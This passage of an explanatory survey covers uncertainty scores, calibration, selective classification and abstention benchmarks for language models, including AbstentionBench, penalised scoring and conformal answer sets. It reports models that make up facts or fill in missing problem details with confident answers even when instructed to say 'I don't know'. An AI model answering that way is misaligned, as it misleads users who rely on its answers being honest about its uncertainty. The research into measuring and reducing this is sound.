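| Degree matrix, NLI | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse on average in every setting that went beyond questions with one answer. Semantic density and stated confidence were best when there was one answer, but sequence entropy and semantic entropy were best when all three types appeared together. These values cover rejection rates up to 75%, so they are not directly comparable with those of the older benchmark.

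Goloburda and colleagues explain the drop on questions with several answers by a calculation. If N answers are equally good and a model divides its probability equally among them, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of ln N. With ten good answers, the uncertainty is 2.3, even though any of them would be correct. Sampled answers will also disagree, so scores based on agreement will indicate uncertainty even when the model is well informed.

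The results differed widely between models. For sequence probability, PRR on questions with several answers barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.594 to 0.585) and rose slightly for Qwen, but it fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.495 to 0.284 for GPT-4.1. The last two models account for nearly nine-tenths of the average drop. They were also the most accurate in the study, so their PRR values are based on fewer errors. Their larger drops fit the explanation, since a model that can produce more of the valid answers divides its probability among more of them, but the study did not test this directly.

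Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. The models usually picked one reading and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they simply got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen on 0.7% and the other three on none. These rates are partly due to the prompt, which required one short sentence containing only the answer. The test still shows whether a score can flag ambiguous questions when the model has to answer, but it is weak evidence of how often models would ask for clarification in ordinary use.

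On questions with one answer, stated confidence looks much better here than in the older benchmark. Its PRR was 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.437 for Gemma, 0.572 for Qwen, 0.764 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.855 for GPT-4.1. The next best score for GPT-4.1 was 0.605. These results fit the earlier suggestion that small models cannot judge their own knowledge, but GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong, so a few errors could change its PRR considerably. The advantage disappeared on questions with several valid answers, where the PRR of stated confidence fell to 0.295 for GPT-4.1 and 0.076 for Llama 3.3 70B.

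Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The library's scores were designed for models that answer directly, but a reasoning model can reach the same answer by different routes or carry an early mistake through many steps.

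## Selective classification on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest setting for selective prediction, because every answer is either right or wrong. The LM-Polygraph benchmark tested only two small open models and GPT-4o-mini on such questions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. The newest, such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, date from the first half of 2025 and are well behind current models.

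### One response, three scores

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each. Tao and colleagues give every model the same prompt, which requests a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with hedged wording if the model is unsure. They compute three scores from that single response, so all three apply to the same answer.

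The token-probability score is the reciprocal of perplexity, computed over the whole response. Most of the tokens belong to the explanation, so the score mainly measures how predictable the model's wording was. It therefore differs from the probability of a single answer letter, which did well on MMLU in the LM-Polygraph tests.

Stated confidence is the number the model writes. For the hedging score, another model, Llama 4 Maverick, receives the question and the response without that number, and rates from 0 to 1 how certain the response sounds. Tao and colleagues checked this judge on sentences such as "Olga believes it is unlikely that her boss owns a blue car", and its ratings rose with the strength of the wording. They concede that the check was small. It also used only statements that nobody could verify, so it could not test whether the judge gives lower ratings to answers that conflict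 with its own.

A program extracts the letter and the confidence from each response, and the study drops any response the program cannot read. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to about 5,000 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Some reasoning models ran out of tokens before answering. If that happened mostly on hard questions, the results for those models are too favourable.

### Expected calibration error

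The study measures ordering with AUROC and calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, sort the answers into bins by confidence, ten in this study, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The best possible value is zero. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, and bins are 0.1 wide. The table shows two ways the model could assign confidence.

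| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.352 |
| 0.57 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.022 |

In the top row, a threshold of 0.9 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the model is 85% confident in the wrong answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.352. In the bottom row, the model is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. But all ten answers share a bin with an average confidence of 0.578 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is nearly perfect at 0.022.

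The bottom row also shows how much ECE depends on the bins. If the bins were narrow enough to separate 0.57 from 0.59, the ECE would be 0.494. Tao and colleagues repeated their analysis with bins that adapt to the distribution of the scores and got similar results, so their conclusions probably don't depend on the choice of bins.

Real models come close to both rows. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on specialist examination questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 had a useful AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331. Phi-4-reasoning, one of the 80 models, had an ECE of 0.064 with the hedging score, but its AUROC was 0.601, not far above chance. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found high ECE alongside good separation of right from wrong answers, and traced the high ECE to overly concentrated probabilities.

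How the user sets the threshold determines which measure matters more. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compares models that return a probability for each option. At a threshold of 0.90, JEV answered 69% of the questions and got 1.7% of those wrong, while Solar Decide Flash answered 59% and got 12.8% of those wrong. A user who switched from JEV to Solar Decide Flash and kept the same threshold would therefore get more than seven times the error rate. With labelled examples, the user could choose a new threshold for each model, and then only the ordering would matter.

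### Which score worked best

Averaged over all 80 models, the hedging score was best on both measures, beating the next best score by roughly 10%. Tao and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but much of the advantage comes from weak models. Mistral 7B v0.1 got 26% of the questions right, and its AUROC was 0.760 with the hedging score and 0.495 with stated confidence. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often don't follow the requested format or leave out signs of doubt. The judge rates such responses as uncertain, and many of them are wrong. In these cases, the score detects a failure to follow instructions, which is useful for filtering but is little evidence of how well the model can recognize its own limits.

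The advantage disappears among stronger models. Across 18 models in the study that answered more than 75% of the questions correctly, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.746 and the hedging score had an average of 0.744. A user of a capable model would gain little from paying for a judge.

Sampling helped more than any of the three scores once the model was large enough. In a side experiment, Tao and colleagues drew ten more responses per question and measured how often they contradicted the original answer. For Qwen3-32B, sampling raised AUROC to 0.817, compared with 0.705 for the hedging score, and cut ECE from 0.218 to 0.082. For Qwen3-0.6B, sampling had an AUROC of 0.628, below the hedging score's 0.763.

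All three scores also worked better in some subjects than in others. With the hedging score, average AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

### Size, reasoning and accuracy

The Qwen3 family gives the clearest comparison across model sizes, because its models had similar training. From 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.526 to 0.689, and its ECE fell from 0.663 to 0.228. Most of the AUROC improvement came among the smaller models, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.712. The AUROC of the hedging score fell from 0.763 to 0.705, which fits the explanation that the judge was detecting badly formed responses from the small models.

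Qwen3 models can also answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The table shows the published figures averaged over the eight model sizes that Tao and colleagues tested in both modes.

| Score | AUROC, standard | AUROC, reasoning | ECE, standard | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Hedging | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

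Reasoning improved every score on both measures and made token probability the best score for ranking answers. Average accuracy also rose from 56% to 77%, which alone can lower ECE, although Tao and colleagues present the improvement as one that does not need higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average stated confidence would then have been about 0.91 in standard mode and 0.93 in reasoning mode, so it would have hardly changed while accuracy rose. The gain in AUROC is better evidence that reasoning helps, since getting more answers right does not by itself raise AUROC.

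Tao and colleagues also argue that high accuracy does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Their main example is the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode, which had excellent uncertainty scores and, according to their text, a moderate accuracy of 67%. But their full results list its accuracy as 88%, one of the highest in the study, so the example does not support the claim. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 are better evidence. They had similar accuracy (79% and 77%) but differed in the ECE of stated confidence (0.176 and 0.081) and in AUROC (0.748 and 0.790).

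Accurate models can also be underconfident. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B got 95.7% of multiple-choice questions right with an ECE of 0.123, while Llama 3.3 70B got 95.0% right with an ECE of 0.039. Llama 3.1 was wrong on only 4.3% of questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of its ECE, and most of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence.

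Fine-tuning after the initial training worsened token probability's ECE at all six Qwen3 sizes for which Tao and colleagues published figures for both versions, but improved its AUROC at five of them. For the 30-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.733 and ECE rose from 0.253 to 0.269. These results conflict with the paper's claim that fine-tuning improved both measures for all three scores.

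### A probe of the model's internal states

All these scores use only what the model outputs. Eusebi and colleagues tested whether a model's internal computation contains more information about errors. They used nine open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and five sets of 10,000 four-option questions adapted from the benchmark of Ye and colleagues. Their baseline was the maximum probability, which is the probability of the option the model chooses.

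Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running sum. Eusebi and colleagues track the part of this sum that comes from each layer's multilayer perceptron, at the last position before the answer. The partial sums trace a path, which they describe with eleven features per layer. One feature measures how large the layer's update is compared with the average, another whether it points the same way as the previous update, and another whether it opposes the direction in which the path ends. A logistic regression combines these features with the maximum probability to estimate the chance of an error. The fitting procedure sets many weights to zero, which makes it easier to see which layers matter. Eusebi and colleagues use 80% of the questions to fit the regression and choose its settings, and the rest to test it.

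The table gives the AURC (lower is better), averaged over the nine models and multiplied by 100. The last column is for a larger probe that reads the full internal vectors at every layer.

| Dataset | Task | Maximum probability | Path probe | Average gain | Range of gains | Full-vector probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 21.1 | 16.5 | 4.6 | −0.2 to 21.8 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA | Reading comprehension | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 3.1 |
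| HellaSwag | Choosing a likely continuation | 13.0 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 5.3 | 10.5 |
| HaluDial | Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 23.3 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 to 11.5 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum | Choosing a summary | 34.2 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 9.7 to 21.1 | 10.8 |

The path probe beat the maximum probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. Neither method changes the model's answers, so the difference in AURC comes entirely from how they rank those answers. The average gain on MMLU is less representative than the other averages because Llama 3.2 3B alone accounts for more than half of the total gain. The median gain on MMLU is only 2.0.

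The probe improved most on the maximum-probability baseline where that baseline did worst, partly because a high AURC leaves more room for improvement. On CosmosQA, the baseline was already so good that the probe could add little. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made some of its errors at the highest confidence on all five datasets, which is a serious problem for a system that answers only when it is most certain. The probe removed most of these high-confidence errors.

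The comparison gives the probe an advantage, since it learns from 8,000 labelled questions of the same kind and the maximum probability needs no labelled data. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset. When they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the probe beat the maximum probability in only some cases. The probe is therefore an option for a fixed task with plenty of labelled data, but a poor choice for a general assistant.

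### The gap to a perfect selective classifier

A perfect selective classifier would answer every question it gets right before any it gets wrong. If its accuracy on all questions is a, its accuracy at answer coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the gap as this ideal accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the ten-answer example used earlier to explain AURC, five of the six most confident answers are right, so the gap at 60% coverage is 1 − 5/6 = 0.167. The excess AURC is the average gap over all coverage levels.

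Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of several error terms, each with a different remedy:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make, because some questions are ambiguous or have unreliable labels.
- Approximation error arises when the model is too weak to match that best rule. A larger model can reduce it.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong questions. It equals the average chance of being right on the questions a perfect ordering would select, minus the same average on those the system does select.
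- Statistical error comes from a limited number of test examples n, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- A remainder covers imperfect training and differences between training and test data.

The sum of the terms is an upper bound, so it can exceed the measured gap. The terms also interact, since a stronger model often ranks its answers better too.

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores, as isotonic regression does, cannot reduce ranking error. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw option scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, sometimes can, because it can change the order of questions. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question, and 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16 on another. With a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.44 and 0.38, so the two questions swap places. Such changes are usually small.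 Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 4B on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found that temperature scaling lowered ECE but did not change the gap. Averaging five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

They also compared two sizes of Gemma 3 and concluded that the gap is smaller with the larger model. The last two columns of the table compare the results with random confidence scores, which have an expected excess AURC of about −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy.

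| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC, random confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

The gap shrank, but so did the gap that random confidence would produce. Relative to that baseline, the larger model ranked its answers by confidence no better than the smaller one, so its higher accuracy is enough to explain the improvement.

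To study noise, Rabanser and Papernot split MMLU by how far people and language models agreed on the answers. The 4B model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the least noisy quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random confidence gives an average excess AURC of at most about 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was of little use for deciding which answers to withhold. However, low agreement can also mean that a question is hard, so the split does not separate noise from the model's lack of knowledge.

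## Benchmarks in which the model itself declines to answer

With the uncertainty scores described so far, the model answers every question and a separate threshold determines which answers reach the user. The model itself can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. It may write "I don't know", ask for a missing detail or point out a mistake in the question.

A model that declines on its own gives a single point of risk and coverage, whereas a confidence score gives a whole curve because a user can move the threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why single points are hard to compare. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for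 the second, but it also gives a right answer to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at matched coverage, setting the threshold on the confidence score so that the thresholded method answers the same share of questions as the model that declines on its own.

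### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no definite answer as asked. It combines 17 existing datasets, chosen from a shortlist of 82, with three new ones built from well-known mathematics and science tests. The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups, which can overlap.

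| Kind of question | Why the model should not simply answer |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer, as with unsolved problems and future events |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue, such as that leopards have wings |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience |
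| Underspecified context | The background lacks a needed fact, such as a number in a mathematics problem |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear, for example about which country it means |

For the three new datasets, a program deletes everything before the final question. "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The benchmark also includes the original version, to test whether a model answers it but declines the shortened one.

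A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. The broad definition includes admitting ignorance, asking for clarification, correcting a false premise, and answering with a suitable caveat. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Its instructions also include the label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that this label may be wrong. If the judge relied on the label, it would find abstentions where the benchmark expects them and overstate the models' performance.

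The main measure is recall:

abstention recall = (unanswerable questions on which the model abstained) ÷ (all unanswerable questions)

A model that declined every question would have perfect recall, so the benchmark also measures precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, and they focused on recall.

Ten of the 20 models form the main comparison, and the rest include reasoning models, base models and checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. All 20 date from early 2025 or before. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average recall. Recall varied greatly between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to recall. More accurate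 models were not reliably better at abstaining. They did better on school mathematics problems with missing context, but abstained less on questions about changing facts.

In the best-known result on reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% worse on average in DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B than in the non-reasoning models from which developers had trained them. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. When s1.1 had a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed level on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. However, the 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

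Checkpoints from the training of Tülu 3, an open model, suggest that one cause is reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then got worse during this reinforcement learning. Such a reward gives a model no reason to abstain when the information is insufficient. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, without much loss of precision.

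### Unanswerable questions and uncertain models

AbstentionBench does not measure how well a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge because, except for stale questions, its labels depend only on the question. A model can be confident about an unanswerable question, as Goloburda and colleagues found with ambiguous questions. Models are also often unsure about questions that do have answers. A model that would have to guess an obscure date should decline, but AbstentionBench would count "I don't know" as a mistake because the question has a correct answer.

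A model may answer an unanswerable question even when it has detected the problem. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or impossible conditions, and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. When the models failed to abstain, they either made up the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the model abstained at one of these points. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

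This is good evidence that the information was present in the model. Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation, but the models could infer from the request that something was wrong. Without interruptions, abstention rates varied widely. On the harder of two test sets, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the problems and Qwen3-14B on 54%. On the easier set, Qwen3-14B abstained on 82%.

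### Results on newer models

Newer open models also get worse at abstaining after reasoning training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions did better at abstaining overall. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then kept reasoning.

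Tsvilodub and colleagues added a training reward that penalises reasoning beyond that point. It improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, without a loss in answering. They trained on other questions from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question. They report that all the reasoning models were worse than people at abstaining. However, the 83 people in that comparison had seen examples and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which is easier than recognising unprompted that a question has no definitive answer.

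Larger commercial models abstain well on some tests and poorly on others. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots. They abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. Raising the reasoning level of GPT 5.4 made it abstain less. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on causal questions in data science, some of which the data cannot settle. On its realistic exam, which has only about 16 questions that call for abstention, GPT-6 Astra answered 4.2% of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 48.0%. On the hard exam, which has nearly 60 such questions, the figures were 0.0% and 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra almost never declined a question it should have answered, so it did not get these results by refusing freely. Language models therefore do not always abstain poorly, although success on causal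 questions may not carry over to the wider range of questions in AbstentionBench.

### Penalising wrong answers

When a question has an answer, whether a model should decline depends on its chance of being right. Ordinary accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never lower the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models continue to make up facts. On nearly every major benchmark, they say, a model that guesses when unsure would outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. They see little use in adding more tests for made-up facts while the most prominent benchmarks still reward guessing, and they call for changing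 how those benchmarks are scored.

A scoring rule can remove the reward for guessing by making errors cost more than abstentions. Choose a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. This is Chow's rule in different units, with the penalty for a rejection set at a quarter of the penalty for an error.

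The choice of t determines how much a model should answer. The ten ranked answers used earlier to explain AURC, six of them right, can serve as an example. Under ordinary accuracy, giving all ten is best. With t = 0.75, giving all ten scores 6 − 4 × 3 = −6, and giving only the first three is best, with a score of 3. With t = 0.5, where an error costs 1 point, giving the first six scores 4 and giving all ten scores 2. A model can follow such a rule only if it is told t and has a reasonable estimate of p.

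### Factual questions with three possible grades

SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, popularised grading each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. From these grades, researchers can compute accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempted questions, and their harmonic mean, F. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, F is 0.09 for the model that answers 5% of questions and 0.80 for the one that answers 80%. F thus penalises a model for declining almost everything, but users cannot adjust it to reflect how serious an error is.

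Accuracy over attempted questions can be misleading by itself. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods meant to make models more truthful. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. On SimpleQA, the model that KnowRL's developers published improved from 2.00% to 5.71% in accuracy over attempted questions, but it declined most of the questions, which this measure leaves out. Declining at random would not raise this figure on average, so the model may have become somewhat selective. But it would still answer very few out of 100 such questions correctly.

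Amatya and colleagues did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five methods. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the resulting models on the same questions. On SimpleQA and another set of short questions, none was significantly better than the model without this training. Some of the reproductions were incomplete, and one used only a tenth of the original training, so the study is stronger evidence against the published comparisons than against the methods.

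*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises current models for wrong answers. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalised rule with t = 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Readers can use the published scores to estimate how Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, would compare under other penalties.

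| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 70% |
| Net score (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 wins if errors cost nothing and loses badly if each one costs 3 points. The two models could be equally good at judging their own answers and simply differ in how readily they decline. A fair test would have to match their coverage. (The models also did not have a penalty of 3 points in mind when they answered, so the last row shows only how their existing answers would score.)

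A model can easily lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Scores have risen a long way since the benchmark began. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and the 86 models it tested scored almost the same on those as on the public ones, which is some evidence that models had not simply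 memorised the public questions.

### Training the model or training a selector

Error penalties can also serve as training rewards. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and by default 0 for declining. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such training makes a model better at choosing what to decline or just better at answering. They split the error rate at answer coverage c into separate parts:

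selective risk = (original error rate)/c − answering gain − [(1 − c)/c] × (share of declined questions that the original model got wrong)

The answering gain is the number of errors that training corrects, minus the number of right answers it turns into errors, divided by the number of questions answered. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the model declines 20 questions, including 15 that the original got wrong. Among the other 80, it corrects six errors and gets two wrong that the original got right. That leaves 40 − 15 − 6 + 2 = 21 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 26.3%. A threshold on the original model that also withheld 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, would leave 25 errors, a risk of 31.3%. The difference of 5 percentage points is the answering gain.

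Experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions gave similar results. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong on average. When the original models declined questions by a threshold on token probability instead, the figure was only 59.5%, but with semantic entropy it was 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage was its answering gain, which averaged 5.1 percentage points, so the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain came largely from better answering.

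This suggested training a model only for accuracy and then adding an outside threshold. The table gives the average risk at matched coverage for three kinds of abstention training. In the last two columns, the confidence score comes from a probe of the model's activations.

| Abstention training | Risk of the trained model | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on the accuracy-trained model |
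|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0 for declining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO is clear, but the one over TruthRL is small and depends on the model. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards, the accuracy-trained models had 5.1 points less risk on Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, and 0.3 points more on the other two. The probe also needs answers labelled right or wrong. The stronger reason to prefer an outside threshold to TruthRL is control, because a user can make the system more cautious by raising the threshold, whereas retraining with a different reward may barely change the behaviour. Changing TruthRL's reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence needed for an answer from 0.25 to 0.75. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, coverage moved only from 73.9%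 to 72.7%, and it varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They used the penalised rule multiplied by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Their selector is a copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions to estimate the chance that a proposed answer is right. The baseline was the original model's P(True) score, which they converted to a probability with 500 further questions. They compared both methods on the same answers to 2,000 test questions.

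| Threshold t | Method | Answer coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | P(True) | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.048 |
| 0.65 | Selector | 40.9% | 16.2% | 0.077 |
| 0.85 | P(True) | 0.1% | 0% | 0.000 |
| 0.85 | Selector | 20.9% | 11.3% | 0.008 |

Across both thresholds, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the pooled error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all of the extra coverage came at t = 0.85, where the baseline gave only two answers. At t = 0.65, the selector answered about as many questions as the baseline, with fewer mistakes. Unlike some methods for setting thresholds, neither guarantees a limit on the error rate.

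Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself with the penalised score, in four variants. The differences between the variants were inconclusive because they changed direction between training runs. In the variant trained on each question at several thresholds, raising the threshold t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2 points. This is partly because the training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. If all the responses are answers rather than abstentions, changing t shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. The selector and the reinforcement learning used different data and amounts of computing, so the study does not show which approach is better in general.

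The selector worked less well on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It again beat the baseline on average, but 43% of its answers were marked wrong and its average score was −0.012, below the zero that always abstaining would earn. Some of these answers were correct but did not exactly match a reference answer, as the grading program required. A review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting the grades raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than abstaining, and hardly changed its advantage on TriviaQA. One person did the review, starting from labels proposed by ChatGPT, and most of the study's responses remain unchecked.

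## LLM-Uncertainty-Bench and conformal answer sets for multiple-choice questions

When a model is uncertain between two options of a multiple-choice question, a system can return both instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction determines how many options to return. LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, which Ye and colleagues published in 2024, was the first broad benchmark to compare language models by the size of the resulting sets. Public leaderboards ranked models by accuracy alone, which hides differences in confidence. If two models choose the right option, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.3, they get the same score. Ye and colleagues argue that a benchmark should also capture this difference, and they use set size to measure it. The models they tested all date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but later studies still use the same method.

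### From 16 exam subjects to five tasks

Kumar and colleagues had tried the approach a year earlier on a small scale, with LLaMA-13B and 16 subjects from MMLU. They averaged the option probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test data. With a coverage target of 90%, the average answer set contained 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic, with the other subjects in between. The model's top choice was right less often when the set was larger, so set size helped to identify doubtful answers.

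Ye and colleagues extended the test to five tasks with 10,000 questions each: MMLU, CosmosQA, HellaSwag, HaluDial and HaluSum. Eusebi and colleagues later adapted these sets for their probe. Every question has six options. The last two, E and F, are always "I don't know" and "None of the above", and neither is ever correct.

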